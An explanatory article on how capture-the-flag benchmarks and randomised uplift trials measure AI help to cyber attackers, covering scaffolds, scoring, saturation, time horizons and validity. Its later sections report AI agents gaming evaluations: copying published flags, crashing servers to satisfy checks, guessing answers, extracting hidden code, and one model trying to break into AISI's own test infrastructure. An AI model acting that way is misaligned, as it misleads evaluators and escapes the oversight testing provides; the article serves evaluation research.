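# Uplift Trials and Capture-the-Flag Benchmarks: What Each Shows About AI Help for Cyber Attackers

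## What do the two methods measure?

Capture-the-flag benchmarks and uplift trials are two ways to judge how much artificial intelligence (AI) helps people who attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag benchmark, researchers give an AI system a fixed set of hacking exercises on practice systems and count how many it solves by itself. In an uplift trial, some participants attempt hacking tasks with an AI system and others attempt the same tasks without one. Both groups otherwise have the same tools, and the difference in their performance is called uplift.

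AI developers and government institutes run both kinds of test and use the results when deciding how to release or restrict a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that New York and California require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations.

Both methods often use the same sort of exercise, but their results are not interchangeable. A model can solve nearly every exercise in a set and still make little difference to the people who use it, and a model that solves none can make a large difference.

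### An exercise and an experiment

Capture the flag (CTF) is a competition format in which students and professionals practise security skills. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a file or a practice system, and players submit it to prove that they have solved the challenge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes one such challenge from a 24-hour contest at a university. Players received a program that displayed the flag when given the right password, which they had to work out from the program itself. Only a correct flag earned points, with no partial credit. Benchmarks such as *Cybench* (2024) give AI systems tasks of this form and check the flag automatically.

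The AI system in such a test is normally an agent, a language model that runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until it submits the right flag or exhausts its budget. It does this inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and memory. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. When Tang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the contest's 17 challenges, it solved 12 in one scaffold and three in another.

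In a hypothetical uplift trial, researchers give 200 computing students the password program for an afternoon. A coin toss decides which group each student joins. One group has an AI chatbot, a web browser and the usual software, while the control group has only the browser and software. If 60 of 100 students find the flag with the chatbot and 45 of 100 find it without, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this design with 157 participants.

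The control group shows what people achieve without AI. It needs web access, because otherwise the measured uplift would include help that a search engine could provide. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who study the same question in biology, define uplift as novices performing better with AI than with internet-only resources.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the design as two comparable groups from one population, only one of which receives AI access. Any difference in results beyond chance then comes from the AI. Without random assignment, a difference may have other causes. At the university contest, participants with much experience of AI succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they took to an AI assistant, while those with little experience succeeded in 27 per cent. Skill with AI may explain the gap, but the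 experienced users may also have known more about security or been more persistent. All 41 participants had the assistant, so the study had no control group and gave no estimate of uplift.

The difference may not be positive. Paskov and colleagues call the usual term "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI access does not improve performance.

Safeguards complicate both methods. These are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to limit harmful use of a model. OpenAI's *path to astra*, which covers the safety measures for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get round its limits on cyber assistance, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who want to know the most a model can do may switch the safeguards off, while half of the participants with AI in the trial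 by Aguirre and colleagues ran into refusals. A benchmark score and a trial result for the same model can therefore reflect different safeguards.

### Three success rates on one task

Some notation helps to keep the methods apart. Take a single task with a fixed time limit, and let

- **A** be the probability that the AI alone completes it;
- **H** be the probability that a person of a given kind, say a novice, completes it with ordinary tools, including web search;
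- **HA** be the probability that the same kind of person completes it with those tools and the AI. (HA is one symbol, not H multiplied by A.)

A capture-the-flag benchmark estimates A, the AI's success rate when working alone, averaged over the benchmark's challenges. An uplift trial estimates HA − H, the success rate of people with AI help minus the success rate of people without it. Since HA cannot exceed 1, uplift cannot exceed 1 − H.

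Uplift is HA − H, which does not include A, so estimating uplift from a benchmark score requires an assumption about how people use the AI. The natural assumption is that a person with the AI does at least as well as the AI alone (HA ≥ A), because the person could simply hand over the task. Uplift is then at least A − H, but calculating this minimum still requires a measurement of H, which a benchmark of AI systems does not provide. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled broke into a simulated company network in every completed run in December 2026. A was therefore close to 1 for that task, but H and HA are unknown because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

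The figures below are illustrative. They show three ways in which A and uplift come apart.

| Illustrative case | A | H | HA | Uplift (HA − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People already succeed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| AI helps with one hard phase | 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| People use the AI badly | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

An AI can add little uplift on a task that most people already complete without it. Nine in ten participants finish with a web browser, which caps uplift at 10 points however good the AI is. A small trial with 100 people in each group might not detect even the 6-point uplift in the table, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points. The same AI could still help the same people a great deal on a harder task.

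An AI can greatly help a person with the hardest phase of an attack and still score zero on a benchmark, because an attack succeeds only if every phase does. Suppose an attack has three phases, and a person who reaches each one gets through it with probability 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The person's chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.14. An AI that raises the middle probability to 0.7 increases that chance to about 0.50. But if the same AI always fails the last phase when working alone, it scores zero on a benchmark that gives credit only for the final flag.

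Something similar happened with the password program. The agent's environment had no display, so it could not open the program's window, and it used its whole budget trying. Its developers later returned to the five challenges it had failed and steered it by hand. On this one, someone experienced with such puzzles told it to study the code instead of running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look further into the code. The agent then found the flag, and it solved one more of the five in the same way. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and agents complement each other. The result is weaker evidence of uplift, because the helpers were specialists and nobody tested whether they would have solved the two challenges without the agent.

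The assumption that HA is at least A fails when people use the AI badly. In the table, participants with the AI succeed three times in ten, although they would succeed nine times in ten if they just handed it the task. Something similar happened in the university contest. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams, using a model that participants could also reach through their chat assistant. Many participants pasted in the challenge text and wrote something like "solve this". Participants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the commands the assistant suggested, and those who knew little about security tended to follow a wrong idea for a long time. Tang and colleagues conclude that prompting was the main bottleneck. The interface probably contributed too. Agents ran commands directly and had up to three attempts at each challenge, whereas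 participants often did little more than copy commands and results between the assistant and their own machines.

### Four kinds of help

The success rate on a task measures only part of what people mean by uplift. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, "throughput uplift", which covers scale and speed, and new risks that autonomous systems create. Speed and scale are also worth separating because tests detect them differently, which makes four kinds of help.

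**AI help could let more people carry out attacks.** A trial with novices measures this directly, as a rise in the share who finish. A benchmark gives indirect evidence. If an agent needs no guidance, an attacker needs only enough skill to install and start it.

**Faster attacks.** Both methods can record time, but a benchmark has no human times for comparison unless someone collects them separately. In trials, researchers often compare only the participants who finished, but AI may have helped weaker players finish, so the finishers in the two groups may differ in skill. Faster teams also don't always solve more challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with AI solved challenges faster on the training platform Hack The Box, while the top human team solved more of them.

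A trial in which each participant works on one practice target cannot show whether AI helps an attacker run more attacks at once. The running costs recorded in benchmarks offer a rough hint. The best agent at the university contest used about four hours of computing time and $95 for the whole set of challenges, and someone with more money could run many copies side by side. The hint is only rough because attackers in a practice exercise don't have to choose victims or maintain infrastructure.

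An uplift trial could show that AI enables attacks no one could mount before only if its control group consisted of the best human experts and all of them failed. Trials with novices cannot show this. Neither can an ordinary CTF challenge, because its author knows a solution from the start. AISI's simulated network came closer, because its builders planted no route through it and the agents devised new techniques along the way. But AISI tested only the AI, so the result does not show whether a skilled human team would have failed.

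### From a test result to harm

For AI help to result in damage to a hospital or company, the AI system must have the relevant capability and a person must get useful work out of it. That person must then attempt an attack on a real target and get past its defences, and the intrusion must cause damage. Benchmarks measure the system's capability, and trials measure what people get out of it, though with volunteers in place of criminals. Neither method covers attacks on real targets or the damage that follows.

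Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the path to harm into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Their product is the expected yearly loss. To use invented numbers, if 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $1 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 4 per cent, the loss doubles. If AI also attracts another 100 attackers, the loss doubles again, but neither a benchmark nor a trial measures the number of attackers.

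Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows how a model's capability can fail to increase attacks. Language models write fluent emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found no sign in the figures of the surge that many people expected after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, and another count fell sharply that spring after a provider of free web domains shut down. They infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back, although they allow that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the tools. The figures predate today's agents and are weak evidence about them, but agents too will make little difference if they help only with steps that weren't holding attackers back.

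CTF challenges also differ from real attacks because they have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that future tests should include them. AISI's network did run automated protection software, but no security team watched it.

Researchers discuss such gaps under three headings, which Paskov and colleagues take over from the social sciences:

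- **Construct validity** is the extent to which a study measures what it claims to measure. A flag taken from an undefended practice system may be a poor stand-in for a successful attack.
- **Internal validity** is the soundness of the causal comparison within the study. It suffers if members of the control group quietly use a chatbot.
- **External validity** is the extent to which the result holds for other people, settings and times. A trial with students may not describe criminals, and a result can date quickly as models improve and people learn to use them.

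## How does a capture-the-flag benchmark produce its score?

A benchmark score is an average over many attempts that all follow the same routine. *Cybench* is a good example because its developers, at Stanford University, published both the tasks and the agent. Its 40 challenges come from four professional-level competitions held from 2022 to 2024, and they cover skills such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

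### One run, from prompt to flag

One of the 40 challenges is a practice website whose login page requires a password and one-time codes. At the start of a run, the agent receives a prompt with instructions to capture the flag on a named server and a list of the challenge's files. The files include the website's source code, which contains a dummy flag. The real flag is only on the server, so the agent cannot succeed just by reading the files.

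The agent works inside a container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer. The agent's container runs Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. The practice website runs in a second container on the same network.

The scaffold then sends the model the prompt and a record of recent steps, and the model replies with written reasoning and one command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record, and repeats the cycle. In the original *Cybench* agent, the record held only the last three exchanges, so the model lost earlier findings unless it copied them into a running log. To solve the website challenge, the agent has to find login details in the source code, notice an error in how the site checks the codes, and use both to get in.

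In the 2024 tests, a run could last at most 15 cycles, and most models could write at most 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per reply. Testers now allow far more. AISI has given models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its harder challenges.

A small program records 1 if the model's answer matches the correct flag or if the flag appears in the output of a command, and 0 otherwise. This check is fast and doesn't depend on a marker's opinion, but it cannot show why a run failed. A model that refuses to try scores 0, just like a model that tries and fails. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes "soft refusals" by gpt-oss-120b, which outlined strategies for some challenges without carrying them out. *Cybench* changed its prompt after refusals in early trials, telling the model that it was a security expert taking part in an exercise.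 After that, only two of the eight models refused on ethical grounds.

A model would also score zero on a broken challenge, so the developers wrote a solution script for every task and run the scripts automatically to confirm that each flag can be obtained.

Cybench also divides its challenges into intermediate questions, such as which file contains the login details, to measure how far an agent gets before it fails. Headline scores normally count only captured flags, and the two ways of scoring rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured the most flags without guidance, at 17.5 per cent, while OpenAI's o1-preview captured 10 per cent. On the intermediate questions, o1-preview came first with 46.8 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

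### From attempts to a percentage

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5 per cent by solving seven of 40 challenges. One more would have added 2.5 points, so a small gap between two models may be due to chance. Testers can reduce the error by adding challenges and repeating runs. AISI averages five or ten runs, yet its margins of error remain wide on the hardest tasks. The personal blog monkfrom.earth lists AISI's expert-level results as 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a margin of error of 8.0 points, and 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a margin of 8.7 points. These margins are too wide to say which model is better.

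Testers must also decide how many attempts count. The usual notation is pass@1 for the success rate on a single attempt and pass@k for the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This formula works for a single task but not for an average across tasks. noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* relays OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every task had offered the same 55.9 per cent chance, four attempts would have solved about 96 per cent. Some tasks must therefore have been easy for the model and others nearly impossible, so that extra attempts helped little. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 per cent on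 the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four.

Developers differ in how many attempts they count. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses pass@12 for its CTF test, a selection from the university-level NYU CTF Bench. The public *Cybench* leaderboard uses pass@1. Counting several attempts is a fair test when an attacker could fail unnoticed and keep trying, but pass@1 is more informative when the first failure would raise an alarm.

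### How much does elicitation move a score?

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, including the choice of scaffold. *Cybench* tried four scaffolds with its two strongest models and counted the best of three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15 per cent when it replied with bare commands and 20 per cent with a fuller terminal. The same terminal reduced GPT-4o's score from 17.5 to 10 per cent. *Cybench* concludes that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, but the largest of these differences is only three challenges. Tang and colleagues' study of a university contest gives stronger evidence that scaffolds matter, because the same model did far better in one scaffold than in another.

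Attackers can also improve an agent themselves. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* reports a relative improvement of more than 40 per cent on InterCode CTF, an easier set of challenges, using eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor or the equivalent. A 40 per cent relative improvement would raise a score from 50 per cent to 70 per cent. Hacking tasks suit this kind of improvement because an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt worked.

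A longer time limit also raises scores. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break encryption algorithms. When the limit rose from two hours per task to sixteen, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went from solving 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks to solving 47. In the second tier, it solved 57 tasks it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously solved. The paper attributes the 12 new failures to chance. If so, chance probably also explains some of the 57 gains. The paper suggests that the longer limit gave the model time to build and run its attacks but did not make it better at cryptanalysis.

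### Real vulnerabilities in place of puzzles

The designer of a CTF challenge puts the weakness there on purpose, but other benchmarks use weaknesses that programmers created by accident. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 of them, from 188 software projects. The agent receives the code and a written description of the weakness, and must produce an input that triggers it. The check is still automatic, even without a flag. As Epoch AI explains, an attempt succeeds if the input crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one.

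*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also uses real systems and tests agents as both attackers and defenders. It measures results in dollars, whereas *Cybench* rates the difficulty of its challenges by how long human teams took to solve them.

A test that uses real software can still be unrealistic. A *CyberGym* agent is given a description of the flaw, so its score does not measure whether it could have found the flaw by itself. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 920 vulnerabilities that agents must discover, reproduce and repair. Crashing a program is also easier than taking control of it. ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities, requires the agent to run code of its own choosing on the target. The agent proves it has done this by reading out a secret string, much like a flag, and a language model then judges whether the agent used the intended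 vulnerability.

Agents can find new vulnerabilities in real software, but not in a puzzle with a known answer. *CyberGym* led to the discovery of 34 previously unreported vulnerabilities.

### Which benchmarks are saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *Cybench* reached this point in less than two years. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100 per cent at pass@1. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 challenges because its infrastructure could not run the others.

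The best score on *CyberGym* was about 20 per cent when it launched in 2025. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that by June 2026 a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had reached 85.6 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8 per cent. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, even though these scores are below 100 per cent. About 5 per cent of its descriptions are too vague to identify the vulnerability, and the prompt does not make clear that a crash from some other flaw won't count.

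ExploitGym has a low ceiling for a different reason. Its developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of its vulnerabilities let an attacker run code. If so, GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4 per cent is about two-thirds of the possible maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, a component that runs JavaScript. The model scored only 39.0 per cent on a version of ExploitBench labelled June to August 2026, so new material can make a saturated test useful again. All three scores come from OpenAI, which switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

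| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Recent high score | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Recover a flag | 100%, Mythos Preview (*Section 3*) | None |
| CyberGym | Trigger a described flaw | 85.6%, GPT-5.5-Cyber (Machine Heart) | Probably little |
| ExploitBench | Exploit a described flaw in V8 | 100%, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | None in the original set |
| ExploitGym | Run code through a described flaw | 42.4%, GPT-6 Astra (noze) | Yes, up to a ceiling of about 65% |

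A test that no longer separates the leading models may still separate weaker ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives *Cybench* scores of between 17 and 27 per cent for four models, each allowed ten attempts at each challenge. Models are also weaker at some skills than others. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved every task in network attack and in vulnerability research. It solved only 52 per cent of the tasks in evasion, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent.

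Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' success rate on the company's hardest tier of challenges was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60 per cent by late autumn. Irregular averaged results across whichever models were leading at the time and changed its scaffolds during that period, so better scaffolds may explain part of the rise.

### Human time as a scale of difficulty

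A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. *Cybench* rates each challenge by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 the agents, working without guidance, solved no challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. For 73 per cent of the challenges up to that limit, at least one run succeeded.

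First-solve times come from actual performance, whereas a competition's points reflect the organisers' guess, before anyone has played, at how hard each problem is. But first-solve times describe the fastest of many teams, not a typical expert, and team members may work on a problem together. Peters (2025) used first-solve times to estimate other human times in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. When a reader raised this objection, he agreed and thought it might help explain why his results were so much lower than similar ones for software engineering.

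Peters was estimating a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Researchers collect tasks with known human times, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A common form of the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = T the chance is one half, so T is the 50 per cent horizon. An 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. With b = 1 it is a quarter of T, and a model with a 50 per cent horizon of three hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 45 minutes.

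Peters put the 50 per cent horizon of the best models at six minutes in mid-2025. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the weaknesses of that estimate. He had run each task only once, relied heavily on AI to estimate human times, and taken all his longer tasks from CTF competitions. He and Jack Payne then extended the work at Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes the resulting dataset of 291 tasks, which draws on seven benchmarks, including *Cybench* and *CyberGym*, and has time estimates that ten security professionals helped to calibrate. The researchers found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.

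OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The larger budget therefore increased the horizon by more than Lyptus would expect from eight months of new models.

The 10.5-hour figure may be too high, however. According to an online summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the researchers used the larger budget only on tasks the model had failed. A second attempt at a failed task can only raise the score, so some of the gain may come from the extra try rather than the extra tokens. The summary also puts the longest task at 6.8 hours of human time. If so, the researchers got 10.5 hours by extending the curve beyond their longest task. The human times are also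 uncertain. According to *Think Fast* (2026), only 36 of the 127 tasks in CyBashBench, the component with the shortest tasks, have measured times.

Most of the increase from six minutes to 3.1 hours must come from the better method rather than from progress. If progress explained all of it, the doubling time would be less than two months, far shorter than in the trend Lyptus found within its own data.

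### How AISI ran out of difficult tasks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the same idea to the institute's own tasks. AISI assigns each task the time an expert would need. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then gives each model a simple scaffold and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

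AISI estimates the rate of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 this gave a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At that rate, a horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier rate. Leaving out any single model moves the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

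AISI cannot say how much better, because it has too few tasks that these models fail. The position of the curve depends on the task length at which a model goes from succeeding to failing. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the token limit. These results fit a horizon slightly longer than the longest task or far longer.

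The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps the method usable for now. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit understates what models can do, but AISI accepts this so that it can compare old and new models on equal terms. A model that runs out of tokens may fail a task it has the skill to finish, so the horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. AISI is developing harder tests, including simulated networks with active defences.

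### Why testers still use these benchmarks

Once the tasks exist, a benchmark is easy to repeat. AISI has compared models on 70 tasks with five attempts at each, or 350 runs per model. A trial on that scale would need hundreds of working sessions from human participants. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can also compare models released at different times. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, performed about as well on the tasks as the strongest models released four months before it.

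Developers can run the same tests before releasing a model, in time to change its safeguards or restrict access. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version, which did better. An agent can start the same tasks afresh for every version, but a trial would need new participants each time because the first group would already know the answers.

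## How well do benchmark scores predict real attacks?

Four things must be true for a high benchmark score to be a sign that a model would help attackers. The model must have captured its flags by attacking the practice targets. It must be able to do the same with problems that are new to it. Real targets must be similar enough to the practice ones for the skill to carry over. And the model must give attackers something they could not easily get without it.

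### Did the model attack the target?

The automatic check doesn't test how the agent found the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the full record of commands and outputs for 1,435 attempts by six recent models at 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including *Cybench*. The models recovered 1,056 flags. The records showed an executed attack behind 72.9 per cent of these. For another 10.9 per cent, the agent had worked out the flag in its written reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed the derivation. The other 16.2 per cent had neither an executed attack nor a confirmed derivation behind them.

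In 151 of the unsupported cases, the agent could read the flag without attacking anything. Only 17 involved a remembered or published solution. Real attackers also use secrets left in the open, but a flag may be exposed only because of a mistake in packaging the exercise, and finding it then isn't evidence of skill.

*Cybench* had the largest unsupported share, at 31.0 per cent, though faults in the set-up may have inflated that figure. In one *Cybench* run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the practice website, so it found the flag in a published solution in the organisers' public code repository. The classification also depends on AI judges. Security researchers re-judged 92 runs without seeing the AI verdicts, and agreed with 93.5 per cent of the genuine solves and 86.7 per cent of the cases with no demonstrated attack.

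The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found far less cheating in its own *Cybench* records. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that at least 0.3 per cent of runs succeeded by cheating. This figure is not directly comparable with Milner and colleagues' figure, because CAISI counted flags and solutions that agents had found online and divided by all runs, while Milner and colleagues also counted exposed flags and divided by successful runs only. CAISI found a higher rate, at least 4.8 per cent, on its private version of CVE-Bench, which uses known vulnerabilities in real software. Some models overloaded the server until it stopped responding, which satisfied the automatic check without using the intended vulnerability. CVE-Bench's developers have since closed loopholes of this kind, and agents' success rates fell as a result, according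 to ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

Cheating distorts a result most when it happens on the hardest tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had this problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tasks involved software development, not hacking, but the statistical problem is the same. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the 50 per cent horizon was 11.3 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the horizon was over 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. The margin was so wide because this removed all the data for several long tasks that help determine the curve. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on a judgement, because a model that cheats on a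 task might have been able to solve it honestly.

Cheating on a hacking test can be evidence of hacking skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. On one task, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. The attempt failed and earned no points, but it was closer to a real attack than the exercise was. AISI manually reviews the records before publishing a score and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. It warns that detection may become harder as models improve.

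### Has the model seen the answer before?

Competitors often publish their solutions after a contest, and developers train models on text from the web. A model that has memorised a solution scores higher without having any skill that would work elsewhere.

For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live competitions in 2025, before anyone could have published solutions. The agents solved 6.3 per cent of the live challenges, compared with 14.4 per cent of those in NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023. The agents may have done better on the older challenges partly because they remembered published solutions, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

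Lee and colleagues also told one agent not to use any prior knowledge of the challenge. Across two models, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because chance could have produced the difference, which would be only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of runs were independent. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge that an attacker would want them to use.

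Looking up a solution during the test is a different problem from memorising it in training. When Lee and colleagues gave the agent a web search tool, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent. The logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every answer. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes the 71 cases as memorisation, but the distinction matters in practice because testers can block a website more easily than they can remove what a model has learned in training.

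Blocking the web also makes a test less realistic. AISI leaves internet access on in some of its tests because a capable human attacker would have it. Testers must then either check the records for copied answers or write new challenges that have no published solution.

Results from new competitions suggest that memory is not the main reason for agents' success. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that their agent captured 41 of 45 flags in a contest for AI teams and finished first of 155. In another contest, on the security of industrial equipment, it finished sixth among more than 1,200 teams even though its operators stopped it halfway through. Alias Robotics, the company behind the agent, has a commercial interest in these results, and the agent's design lets people steer it. Still, the agent could not have memorised solutions to new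 challenges.

### What a challenge gives away

A CTF player knows that each challenge has a solution, so it always makes sense to keep trying, whereas a real attacker doesn't know whether a target has a usable weakness. As an invented example, suppose that an agent spends $5 on each target and breaks into 90 per cent of those that have a usable weakness. Each success costs about $5.60 on practice challenges, but about $280 on real systems if only one in 50 has such a weakness and the agent cannot tell which.

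The prompt also states the goal and names the target. An attacker on a company network has to decide which machines and files are worth the effort, and then recognise them.

Benchmarks also don't penalize mistakes. CAISI checked 14 models and found that each had tried to guess a *Cybench* flag on at least one task. None of the guesses worked, but they didn't lower the scores. On a real system, a failed attempt can alert its defenders.

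In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured the effect of some of these differences. They tested ten models on PACEbench, a set of practice systems with known vulnerabilities. The models averaged 0.35 out of 1 on a single vulnerable machine, but 0.18 when they faced several machines, not all of them necessarily vulnerable. Many agents wasted effort on machines that had no exploitable weakness.

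Liu and colleagues conclude that success on a single target is a "poor predictor" of success in such settings. Their results support this for how high the scores are, but less clearly for how the models rank. Models that did well in the easier setting tended to do well in the harder one, with a correlation of about 0.75. With only ten models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The results also call for some caution because the report is inconsistent about a third setting, which included protective software. According to the text, no model succeeded there, but three models have a score of 0.333 in the results table.

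### Do scores track results on live systems?

PACEbench is still a simulation. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored a group of agents on a CTF benchmark and then correlated those scores with the agents' results on live systems.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) comes closest to answering this question. It compares ten professionals with seven agents on a working university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents reported more false findings than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces. False findings waste time in a real security test, whereas a CTF checker just rejects a wrong flag. But the study compares agents with people and doesn't test whether benchmark scores predict how the agents rank. With only seven agents, any correlation between benchmark scores and rank would have a very wide margin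 of error.

Without such a study, it is uncertain whether a benchmark score overstates or understates a particular agent's ability to carry out real attacks, and by how much. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) points out that a CTF-style test can favour agents that fail on realistic targets and can also lead people to reject capable agents that score badly.

### Help that earns no points

Weak elicitation is one of several things that can make a score too low. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a test in which the model had a single response to solve each of 40 public CTF challenges. A real attacker could run the suggested commands, report the errors to the model and ask again. Amazon also ran studies in which experts worked with the model.

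A small budget has a similar effect. Milner and colleagues limited each attempt to $3 and counted any that cost more as a failure. The typical model recovered flags in 36 per cent of its *Cybench* runs, while other testers have reported perfect scores for leading models. The models and scaffolds also differed, and at least one target was unreachable, so the budget is only one possible reason for the gap.

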